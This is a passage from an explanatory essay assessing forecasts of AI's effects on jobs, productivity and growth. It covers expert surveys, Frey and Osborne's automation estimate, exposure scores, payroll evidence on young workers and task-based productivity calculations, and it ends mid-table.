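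There are two reasons not to take the factor of 3.7 too literally. First, capability is much less certain over ten years. If it were uncertain by a factor of 3, the total uncertainty would be a factor of 5.5, and knowing capability would reduce it to 3.7. Second, the three quantities are not independent, because people are more likely to adopt AI that works better. The economists in the survey expected AI to assist 8% of work hours in 2030 if its capabilities advance slowly, but 24% if they advance rapidly. If the link is that strong, knowing how capable AI will be would also considerably reduce the uncertainty about adoption.

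### A survey that separates AI progress from its effects

Karger and colleagues designed their survey to find out whether people disagree more about AI's future capabilities or about how those capabilities would affect the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. They paid people to complete the survey, which took eight hours on average, but only about 3% of the invited experts did. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for experience and region.

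Three scenarios described possible AI capabilities at the end of 2030. A scenario included an ability only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios did not specify how widely people would use these abilities.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
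| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; driving a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Surpassing all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents; helping in any home or factory | 14.0% |

Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% chance, and the public gave it 18.1%. Everyone then forecast economic outcomes, once taking all possibilities into account and again assuming particular scenarios. The table shows the median forecasts. Growth is the average annual growth of US gross domestic product (GDP) over five years, and participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

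| Group | Growth 2025–29, overall | Growth 2025–29, if rapid | Growth 2045–49, overall | Growth 2045–49, if rapid | Participation 2050, overall | Participation 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

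The overall growth forecasts are close to the recent rate of 2.4%, although economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. Their most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected slower growth than the US average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973. The effect on work would be larger. Labor force participation would fall from about 62% in early 2026 to 55%, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that drop, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The median economist expected unemployment of only 6% in 2050, presumably because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

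The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' probability distributions for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid AI progress, and the middle 80% of the pooled distribution ran from about 45% to 65%. At the bottom of that range, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

Karger and colleagues then split the variance of the pooled forecasts into four parts. The table below shows the results for economists' forecasts of growth in 2030. The last column converts each part's share of the variance into a typical difference in the growth rate.

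| Source of variation | Share of variance | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 1.3 points |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% | 0.6 points |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3 points |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.08 points |

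Most of the variation comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The disagreement between economists is almost entirely about how a given level of AI progress would affect growth. The contrast is even larger for participation in 2050, where disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about the scenarios accounts for 0.2%.

### Do they really disagree about economics?

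Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion, writing that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics" (quoted by Karger and colleagues). The published forecasts he collected range from Acemoglu's 0.07 extra percentage points of annual growth to 30 points in a model from Epoch AI. The highest forecasts assume that AI will automate most or all work, whereas Acemoglu's forecast uses estimates for existing AI.

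The 0.3% is small partly because of the economists' other answers. They estimate that rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. A quarter of them give that scenario a probability of at least 20%, and another quarter give it at most 6.7%. That difference of 13 percentage points in probability changes the growth forecast by about 0.13 points. Even if the economists had given rapid progress a 50% chance and left their other answers unchanged, the choice of scenario would have accounted for only about 8% of the variance.

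The result would be very different for people who expect AI to have extreme effects. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled an economy in which AI automates all work within 20 years, and found growth of about 18% a year. If everyone in the survey had expected rapid progress to add 15 percentage points to growth, the choice of scenario would have accounted for over 90% of the variance, even with a 14% probability of rapid progress.

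Another weakness is that Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios for this analysis, because they had collected full distributions only for the rapid one. The economists disagreed most about how likely the slow scenario was. A quarter gave it a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The analysis counts this disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about its economic effects. A rough correction, based on the median growth forecasts of 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate, would raise the part attributed to disagreement about capability from 0.3% to about 2%, which is still much smaller than the part attributed to disagreement about effects.

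The forecasts for 2050 are harder to interpret. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so two economists who both assume rapid progress may imagine very different AI in 2050. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that each scenario mixes mental and physical abilities, that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to the historical data they were shown, and that the sample may leave out people who expect the fastest progress.

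A comparison with the LEAP panel supports their conclusion. When asked some of the same questions in February 2026, the panel's members gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but the two groups' economic forecasts hardly differed. At least for these experts, greater confidence in rapid AI progress doesn't lead to a very different view of the economy.

Cunningham and Karger can both be right, because they compared different people. Different expectations about AI capability probably explain most of the gap between Acemoglu's and Korinek's views. They explain little of the gap between two typical economists, who both doubt that even very capable AI would transform growth within a few years. The Carnegie Endowment's *The AI Labor Debate* likewise finds that the camps in the debate about jobs disagree about both the pace of AI progress and the barriers to adoption.

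None of this establishes which group will be right. A survey can show where experts disagree, but they might all be wrong about the same thing.

### Can AI overcome the limits?

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by how quickly people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities. They say many heads of AI companies hold a contrasting view, "technological determinism", in which superintelligence will remove these human and organisational obstacles by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

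Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes nearly the opposite view. In October 2026 he told economists and bankers at the IMF's meeting in Bangkok to expect "significant, rapid change". In *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he writes that the world is in the early stages of the singularity. His main reason is that AI has begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes on its own. Lin mentions one example, the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November.

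Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though. A proof needs no laboratory, customer or licence, and a computer can check it. Lin notes that many experimental scientists feel very differently about AI's progress than mathematicians do. AI research falls in between, because much of it is programming but it also needs expensive experiments.

People disagree mainly about whether AI will also take over the slow parts of the work. Those who expect gradual change think humans will keep negotiating, taking responsibility and giving permission for a long time. Others expect AI to do much of this too, or new firms to find ways around it. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They find most of these objections unlikely to be decisive if AI can broadly replace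 human labour. But they don't think high confidence is justified, because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate or how tight the physical limits would be.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that they are probably closer to the truth about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that AI may still change human life more than any earlier technology. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), people from both camps agree that AI could still fail at routine tasks in 2029 while having an economic effect comparable to the internet's, and that nobody should let AI improve itself without monitoring.

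In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Many of his opponents expect such a discontinuity, so slow adoption so far is consistent with both views and can't settle the dispute. He goes further in claiming that no achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

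The AI Frontiers article *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* suggests watching which assumptions hold in the real economy. One useful measure would be how much human work it takes to set up AI in an ordinary firm. On the customer-service test τ^τ-Bench, AI models were still far worse than human experts at this setup work. If AI closed that gap in real firms too, one of the main costs of reorganising would fall, and adoption could speed up even if the law and customers' trust stayed the same.

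## How have predictions of AI's effect on jobs held up?

Researchers usually predict AI's effect on jobs by listing the tasks in each occupation and judging which ones a machine could do. The older estimates turned out to be poor guides to which occupations would shrink, and simpler methods did as well or better. In a large sample of US payrolls, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was higher in June 2026 than when ChatGPT appeared. But firms have hired fewer young people into these occupations, and AI may be part of the reason.

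### The 47% estimate

The best known of these estimates is still Frey and Osborne's from 2013, that 47% of US jobs were at risk. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) reconstructs how Frey and Osborne arrived at that figure.

Frey and Osborne started from O\*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks, skills and working conditions of almost 1,000 occupations. They chose 70 occupations they felt sure about and worked with machine-learning experts to label them. An occupation got a 1 if computers could do all of its tasks and a 0 if not. Thirty-seven of the 70 got a 1.

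They then chose nine O\*NET traits that they expected to hold automation back, such as manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. A classifier learned how these traits related to the experts' labels and gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being fully automatable. Frey and Osborne counted everyone in an occupation with a probability of at least 0.7 as at high risk.

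Coelli and Borland found problems at every step. The experts had labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, though the job includes interviewing staff and giving advice. Occupations that needed more dexterity got higher probabilities of automation, the opposite of what Frey and Osborne's theory implies. The cut-off of 0.7 for high risk was also arbitrary. A cut-off of 0.5 would have put 64% of jobs at high risk, and one of 0.9 would have put 31%.

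Osborne and Frey defend the classifier by noting that it correctly predicted most of the labels they hid from it. This is good evidence that it learned to reproduce the experts' labels, but it would have learned their mistakes too. They also point out that the classifier labelled waiters as automatable when the experts had not, and that a restaurant chain without waiters opened in 2016. One chain shows that such a restaurant is possible, but it is little evidence of how many restaurants will want to copy it.

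Other researchers got much lower figures from the same expert labels. A group at the University of Mannheim put 9% of US jobs at risk, and the OECD put the figure at 14% across its member countries. Both used surveys of individual workers, so two people in the same occupation could face different risks. Osborne and Frey object that the Mannheim group also used workers' sex, education and income, which makes a taxi driver with a PhD appear safer from self-driving cars than one without. Estimates based on the experts' judgements about 70 occupations therefore ranged from 9% to 47%, depending on the researchers' methods.

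Osborne and Frey maintain that they never made a prediction. Their paper was not entirely consistent about this, because it also said that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". Coelli and Borland therefore set a lenient test. They asked only whether employment had grown more slowly in the occupations with higher probabilities, not whether 47% of jobs had disappeared.

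Between 2013 and 2018, employment grew by about 7% in the high-risk occupations and 11% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The full set of probabilities predicted employment growth better. Employment in occupations with a probability of 1 grew by 6.6 percentage points less than in those with a probability of 0, a statistically significant difference.

However, economists already had a simpler way to sort occupations, used since 2003, based on whether the work was routine and whether it was manual or cognitive. Routine cognitive jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1% over the five years, while the other three groups grew by 11% to 12%. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for these groups, they detected no further link between Frey and Osborne's probabilities and job growth. One of the largest misses was personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne had put at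 high risk but whose number nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

Five years is a short test of an estimate that Frey and Osborne thought might take "a decade or two" to play out, and the period ended before generative AI arrived. But the routine-task classification predicted employment growth better over the same five years. It still explained only 8% of the variation in growth between occupations, so most of that variation had other causes.

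### Offshoring and the official projections

Economists had already made similar estimates about offshoring. In 2009 Alan Blinder of Princeton estimated that roughly a quarter of US jobs were potentially offshorable. Anthropic notes in a March 2026 report on AI and the labour market that a decade later, employment in most of those jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate. Many of them were presumably jobs that people can do with a computer and an internet connection, which are also the jobs most exposed to language models. The possibility of moving work abroad or to a machine has therefore been a weak predictor of whether it would move.

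The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes employment forecasts with dates and numbers. Each set of projections from its *Employment Projections* (2021) covers ten years. The bureau starts with the size and make-up of the labour force and the growth of the whole economy, then estimates how much labour each industry will need and divides each industry's employment among occupations. The basic method has hardly changed since the late 1970s.

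According to Anthropic, these projections have usually got the direction right but have added little to what a straight-line extension of past trends would predict. In *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, Heppner (2025) finds that the projections also understate changes in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. New technology caused some of the largest errors. The bureau expected the number of data scientists to grow by 23%, but it grew by 553%. The bureau also expected retail sales employment to be stable, but that employment began to fall after 2014.

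This record is sobering because the bureau has better data than almost anyone else. Its caution may still be sensible, because few small occupations grow more than sixfold in a decade, and a forecaster who predicted such growth for every promising one would usually be wrong. But that caution also makes the projections least useful for the occupations that change most.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten, and both periods have now passed.

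US hospitals kept training radiologists, and in 2025 they offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress. Steve Lohr reported in The New York Times that year that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016. Its radiologists were using AI to sharpen images, automate routine work and flag abnormalities. Hinton told Lohr that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

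Hinton's remark combined a forecast about what AI could do with a conclusion about how many radiologists hospitals would need. The conclusion doesn't follow even if the forecast is right. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. Suppose reading images takes 40% of their time and AI makes it instant. Each radiologist could then handle about two-thirds more cases, and a hospital would need just as many radiologists if demand for scans rose by the same amount. To predict employment, Hinton would have needed to know how radiologists spend the rest of their day and how many more scans doctors would order.

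### How exposure scores work

Most current research on AI and jobs relies on exposure scores, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes how those scores were made and how other researchers have used them since.

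For each task in O\*NET, human raters and GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model would at least halve the time it takes, without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone would be enough, 0.5 if someone would first have to build extra software around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks. By this measure, 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half.

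The score of 0.5 for tasks that need extra software is a choice that no data can settle. In an imaginary insurance job, writing to customers takes 40% of the time, updating the company's claims system 30%, and inspecting damaged cars 30%. A language model can help with the letters right away, but it can help with the claims system only after someone connects the two.

| Credit for tasks that need extra software | Exposure of the job |
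|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Half | 55% |
| Full | 70% |

If "highly exposed" means a score of at least 50%, this job qualifies in two of the three cases. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) find that the same thing happens across the whole economy. They had seven AI models rate almost 19,000 pairs of occupations and tasks, then adjusted the ratings using data on how people use Claude. Their index gives fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores with half credit, but more with no credit.

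The scores also depend on which AI model does the rating. Lund and colleagues cite a 2026 study that gave the 2023 instructions to three newer models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. Their ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that even with a single model, more than 20% of the labels changed when only the setting that controls the randomness of its answers was changed. When the model also received relevant news and research to base its answers on, fewer than 1.6% changed.

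Better instructions also seem to help. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used different instructions, which first filter out physical tasks, and three rating models gave average scores of 29, 30 and 34 out of 100. The correlations between these scores and the 2023 ones were about 0.9 across all tasks, but only about 0.4 among tasks that passed the physical filter. The two measures therefore agree mainly that AI can't do physical tasks, and agree much less about which kinds of computer work it can do, which is what forecasters of white-collar employment need to know.

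### Do the scores predict unemployment?

Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested a decade's worth of scores, including Frey and Osborne's and the 2023 ones. Employment figures can hide job losses, because an occupation can grow while some of its workers are replaced by others. So they collected monthly records for 2010 to 2020 from every US state's unemployment insurance office. They defined unemployment risk as the share of an occupation's workers in a state who were receiving unemployment benefits, and measured how much of the variation in this risk the scores explained.

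| Predictors | Variation in unemployment risk explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probabilities | 0.1% |
| The best single score | 10.7% |
| All the scores together | 29.8% |
| Education, skills, state, year and month, without scores | 57.4% |
| The same, with all the scores | 75.5% |

Individual exposure scores predicted poorly, but an ensemble of them did much better. Frank and colleagues conclude that the scores capture different kinds of exposure and that technology contributes to unemployment.

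The ensemble's success is less impressive as a forecast. Frank and colleagues tested the model by repeatedly fitting it to nine-tenths of the records and predicting the rest, but both sets of records came from the same years. A model used to predict unemployment among construction workers in Ohio in June 2014, for example, would probably have been fitted to their unemployment in May and July. That is far easier than predicting 2021 from data that end in 2020. Several of the scores also appeared late in the decade or after it, so nobody could have used them to predict most of these months in advance.

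Another reason for caution is that the unemployment records cover only broad occupational groups, about two dozen in the US classification, and each score takes one value per group. A dozen scores together can largely identify the group, and the model then only has to learn that some groups, such as construction, usually have high unemployment. In the full model, higher values of Frey and Osborne's probabilities and of the 2023 language-model scores go with lower unemployment risk, which is hard to reconcile with a simple story in which exposed workers lose their jobs. The data also end before ChatGPT, so they can't show how language models affect employment.

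Later data have a similar problem. In *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, Ogut and Yin (2026) matched six measures of occupations' exposure to AI to US census survey data for 2015 to 2024, with 8.9 million observations, and estimated how employment changed in more exposed occupations after 2022. The estimates differed by a factor of 11 depending on the measure, and one measure, based on patent text, gave the opposite sign. The other five could be combined into a consistent estimate of lower employment in exposed occupations. But employment trends in these occupations already differed from those in other occupations before 2022, especially during the pandemic, so Ogut and Yin don't interpret the estimate as an effect of AI.

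A researcher who reports results from only one score therefore leaves out a large part of the uncertainty, which the usual margins of error don't include.

### Counting what people use AI for

Anthropic tries to address some of these problems with a measure it calls observed exposure. A task counts only if it is feasible according to the 2023 scores and Anthropic sees enough work-related use of Claude for it. Tasks that people hand over to Claude completely count fully, and tasks they do with Claude count half. Anthropic then averages across the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time each takes.

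The results are much lower than the theoretical scores. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers were the most exposed occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no observed exposure.

This measure is more useful for forecasting employment because it partly accounts for adoption. But it covers only Anthropic's customers, so it leaves out a lawyer who uses a specialised legal product built on another model. Anthropic also filters tasks by the 2023 scores, so a task that GPT-4 wrongly rated as impossible for AI stays at zero however many people use Claude for it.

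To check the measure, Anthropic compared it with the official job projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 points of observed exposure, projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower, while the theoretical scores show no such relationship. The check is weak, given the record of those projections, and agreement between two forecasts doesn't make either right. The relationship also depends on the date of the usage data. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compared the same projections with five rounds of data on what consumers use Claude for. In the December 2024 data, more exposed occupations had slightly better prospects, though the difference could have been due to chance. In the February 2026 data, they had worse prospects, and the difference was statistically significant. Because the projections were the same throughout, the change came from shifts in who was using Claude and for what.

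### What has happened to employment so far?

There is little sign of AI in overall unemployment. Anthropic compared the quarter of US workers most exposed to AI with those who had no exposure, and found no significant change in the gap between their unemployment rates since ChatGPT's release. Its method could have detected a change of about one percentage point. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, used a different exposure score and came to the same conclusion. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth.

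Young workers are the main exception. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with payroll records up to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

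The 16% decline in the 2025 version came from a different calculation, which adjusted for changes at each firm. By the new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four percentage points in about a year.

The 19% gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people in these occupations, not because 19% of them lost their jobs. The rate at which young workers left their jobs also fell. Total employment in the sample still rose by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

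Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that they have not estimated the effect of AI. They compare young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, and the table shows how much the gap between the two groups depends on which factors they take into account.

| Data and adjustment | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Payroll data to June 2026, no adjustment | −18 points |
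| Adjusted for sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Adjusted for remote work | −15 points |
| Adjusted for share of graduates | −9 points |
| Adjusted for all three | −8 points, not statistically significant |
| Payroll data, 2022 to 2024 only | −13 points |
| National survey, 2022 to 2024 | −2 points, not statistically significant |

Adjusting for education changes the estimates most, and it is hard to know whether to do it. If the pandemic harmed recent graduates' education, or firms wanted fewer of them for other reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller, adjusted estimates are better. But language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If AI harms graduates' job prospects for that reason, adjusting for education removes part of the effect being measured.

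The difference between the payroll data and the national survey is just as troubling. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI, and it includes only firms present for the whole period. New companies, which it leaves out, may have hired some of the young people that older ones didn't. The survey is noisier and ends in 2024, before much of the decline.

Employment of young people in the exposed occupations had also diverged from that in the least exposed ones before ChatGPT. It rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations early in the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. Roughly 13 of those 30 points reversed the earlier rise. That reversal was complete in late 2022, but the fall continued for more than three years.

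The timing of the decline gives some support to both sides. SIEPR notes that hiring in exposed occupations began to weaken after the US central bank raised interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT, and that AI models were still very limited then. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added more controls in response to these concerns, the decline didn't become noticeable until 2024. AI was better and more widely used by then, so an effect is more plausible.

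The best evidence that AI is involved is that young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them. Where people mainly use it to help with their work, young people's employment showed no clear decline, and employment of workers over 40 was slightly higher. Interest rates, remote work and poor schooling would not obviously produce this pattern. In its own analysis of a government survey, Anthropic also found that young people were 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though this was only just statistically significant.

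I'd expect some part of the decline to be due to AI, but nobody can yet say how large a part.

 

Evidence from Denmark is stronger than comparisons of occupations because it concerns people known to use AI, whereas most US studies infer who is affected from exposure scores. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked data on which workers had adopted AI chatbots to records of their employers, hours and pay. According to SIEPR's summary, AI changed what people did at work and how they divided their time, but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. However, the study predates the AI agents of 2026, and a study of existing workers can miss people whom firms never hired, who seem to account for the US decline.

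Surveys of firms also suggest small effects. In US Census Bureau data cited by SIEPR, 5% of firms report that AI has changed their headcount, and as many report gains as losses. Another study found that employment at firms grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI. AI may not have caused this growth, since firms that are already growing may be more likely to adopt it.

Customer service representatives and computer programmers top Anthropic's ranking, so one would expect larger effects in call centres and programming. The 5.3% fall in call-centre employment that Revelio Labs found is just under 2% a year. It follows a decade of growth and is consistent with the ranking. However, SIEPR reports that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, though more slowly, and that over the past year advertisements for software developers had increased faster than those for other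 jobs. Although the ranking identified two occupations where people use AI heavily, a forecaster could not have used it to predict that employers would respond so differently.

### Amodei's unemployment warning

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Others often repeat this warning in a stronger form. SIEPR, for example, omits "entry-level" and gives the unemployment figure as 20%.

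The earliest date in his range has passed without the predicted effects, but the latest is May 2030, so the forecast is still open. US unemployment was roughly 4% in early 2026, according to Anthropic's report. To reach even 10% by May 2030, it would have to rise by about 1.4 points a year. Since 2022 it has risen by about 0.2 points a year, and by no more among workers exposed to AI than among others.

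For entry-level jobs, the closest available figure is the 11% fall in young people's employment in the more exposed occupations. If that decline continued at the same rate, young people's employment in those occupations would be about 22% below its November 2022 level by May 2030. That would be a serious loss for people starting their careers, but less than half the loss Amodei described. For his prediction to come true, the decline would have to speed up a great deal, which could happen if AI went from doing most of a job to doing nearly all of it. Unemployment among recent graduates had already reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

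According to Anthropic's report, if every worker in the most exposed tenth of occupations were laid off and stayed unemployed, overall unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%. That is near the lower end of his range and more than twice what the median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected for 2050 after rapid AI progress.

Amodei said this "could" happen and gave no probability, so the forecast can't receive a Brier score even in 2030. The unemployment rate may also be the wrong measure, because it would miss young people who return to education or stop looking for work. Anthropic found no rise in unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations, although fewer were starting jobs in them. If AI mainly affects hiring, Amodei could be wrong about unemployment but partly right about entry-level jobs.

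## How have forecasts of productivity and growth held up?

Most forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth cover ten years and date from 2023 or later, so nobody can score them yet. Economists have so far found little sign that AI has raised US productivity. The most cautious forecasts imply this result, but it also fits some optimistic forecasts in which the gains come late.

### The usual calculation

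Economists usually forecast total factor productivity (growth not due to more labour or capital). A result called Hulten's theorem links it to savings on individual tasks:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of output in affected tasks × average cost saving on them

If tasks that make up 10% of output become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same goods with 2% fewer resources, or about 2% more goods with the same resources.

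In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu (2025) estimates that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. He multiplies the share of output that AI affects by the average cost saving. AI could help with tasks that make up 19.9% of output, and he expects it to be worth using for 23% of them, so it affects 4.6% of output. It saves 27% of the labour cost of those tasks, and labour accounts for 57% of their total cost, so the overall saving is about 15%.

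Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept his formula but changed three of the four inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output in tasks AI could help with | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 | What AI can do |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | The price of AI and of adopting it |
| Labour cost saved on them | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | What AI can do and how well people use it |
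| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 | The structure of the economy |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 | |

No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply. Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 percentage points a year, the same as Acemoglu's estimate, when they use the lowest value they considered plausible for every input, and 1.24 when they use the highest.

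The first input, the 60% share of tasks, matters most and is also the weakest part of Aghion and Bunel's estimate. It comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require, and they assume that the share of tasks is close to the share of output. The 40% saving comes from experiments in writing, programming and customer service, where AI is unusually helpful. Combining the two figures means assuming that AI would help about as much as in those experiments with three times as many tasks as Acemoglu counted.

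Their argument about the second input is stronger. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time, and using it for the next ten years assumes that AI won't get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50%. If costs halved every year, the share would be about 80%.

Acemoglu estimated the saving on each task by averaging two experiments, which found gains of 40% for analysts and 14% for customer service staff. Aghion and Bunel added an experiment in which programmers gained 55.8%, and noted that the customer service gain had grown to about 25% within months. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed many more studies and found gains of 20–60% in controlled trials but 15–30% in real workplaces. Acemoglu's figure fits the workplace results better. Even the workplace gains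 may be too high for a whole economy, because over 70% of the experiments tested simple, well-defined tasks.

### Which inputs are out of date?

All three disputed inputs reflect the AI of 2024 or earlier. The lists of tasks AI could help with predate agents that can work for hours on their own, and the experiments used even older tools. The price of a given level of ability has also fallen faster than Aghion and Bunel assumed. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. That alone would cut the computing cost of the same work by two-thirds a year, compared with Aghion and Bunel's 22%. But cheaper computing doesn't make it cheaper to retrain staff or connect AI to a company's old software.

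These changes would probably all raise the estimate. For example, if AI could help with 40% of output and were worth using for half of that, Acemoglu's other inputs would give a ten-year gain of 3.1%, more than four times his result.

Even with current inputs, the calculation would assume that firms adopt AI wherever it is profitable. Carollo and colleagues find that AI use is growing rapidly, but that most firms still use it little or not at all. If firms adopted only half of the profitable uses within ten years, the gain would be half as large.

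### What the formula leaves out

Output can grow by more than total factor productivity, because firms invest more when production becomes more efficient. In a standard growth model where labour earns 60% of income, a 0.7% productivity gain eventually raises output by about 1.2%. Forecasts of GDP and total factor productivity can therefore differ even when they rest on the same assumptions about AI.

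The formula also counts only savings on work that people already do, leaving out new products and new kinds of work. This omission may be serious. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US executives and found that productivity gains from AI seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. The executives also perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure, so their account of the causes may be unreliable too.

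AI's largest long-term effect on growth could come from speeding up research. Making tasks cheaper gives the economy a one-off gain spread over the years of adoption, after which growth returns to its old rate. But if AI helps people find new ideas faster, it can raise the growth rate. If annual growth were permanently 0.1 percentage points higher, the economy would gain as much in seven years as Acemoglu forecasts it will gain from AI in ten. Aghion and Bunel exclude this effect because they can't estimate its size or timing, and they point out that someone still has to test AI's ideas. An AI system can suggest millions of new materials, but laboratories have to check which ones work.

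They also say their estimate could be too high, because a few large companies control much of the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep out newer firms with better ideas.

Aghion and Bunel's other method uses past technologies instead of task-level inputs. If AI raises productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 percentage points a year. If it resembles information technology in the US after 1995, it will add 0.8. These are useful base rates, but both come from technologies already known to have succeeded. The timing is also debatable. Aghion and Bunel say that electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity, and they count AI's 30 years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so the gains should arrive about now. Counting from the release of ChatGPT would put them in the 2050s.

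### What do the productivity figures show?

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau had first estimated 3.6% for that quarter, so a single quarter is a poor basis for conclusions about AI.

| US measure | Period | Growth |
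|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | End of 2007 to end of 2019, per year | 1.5% |
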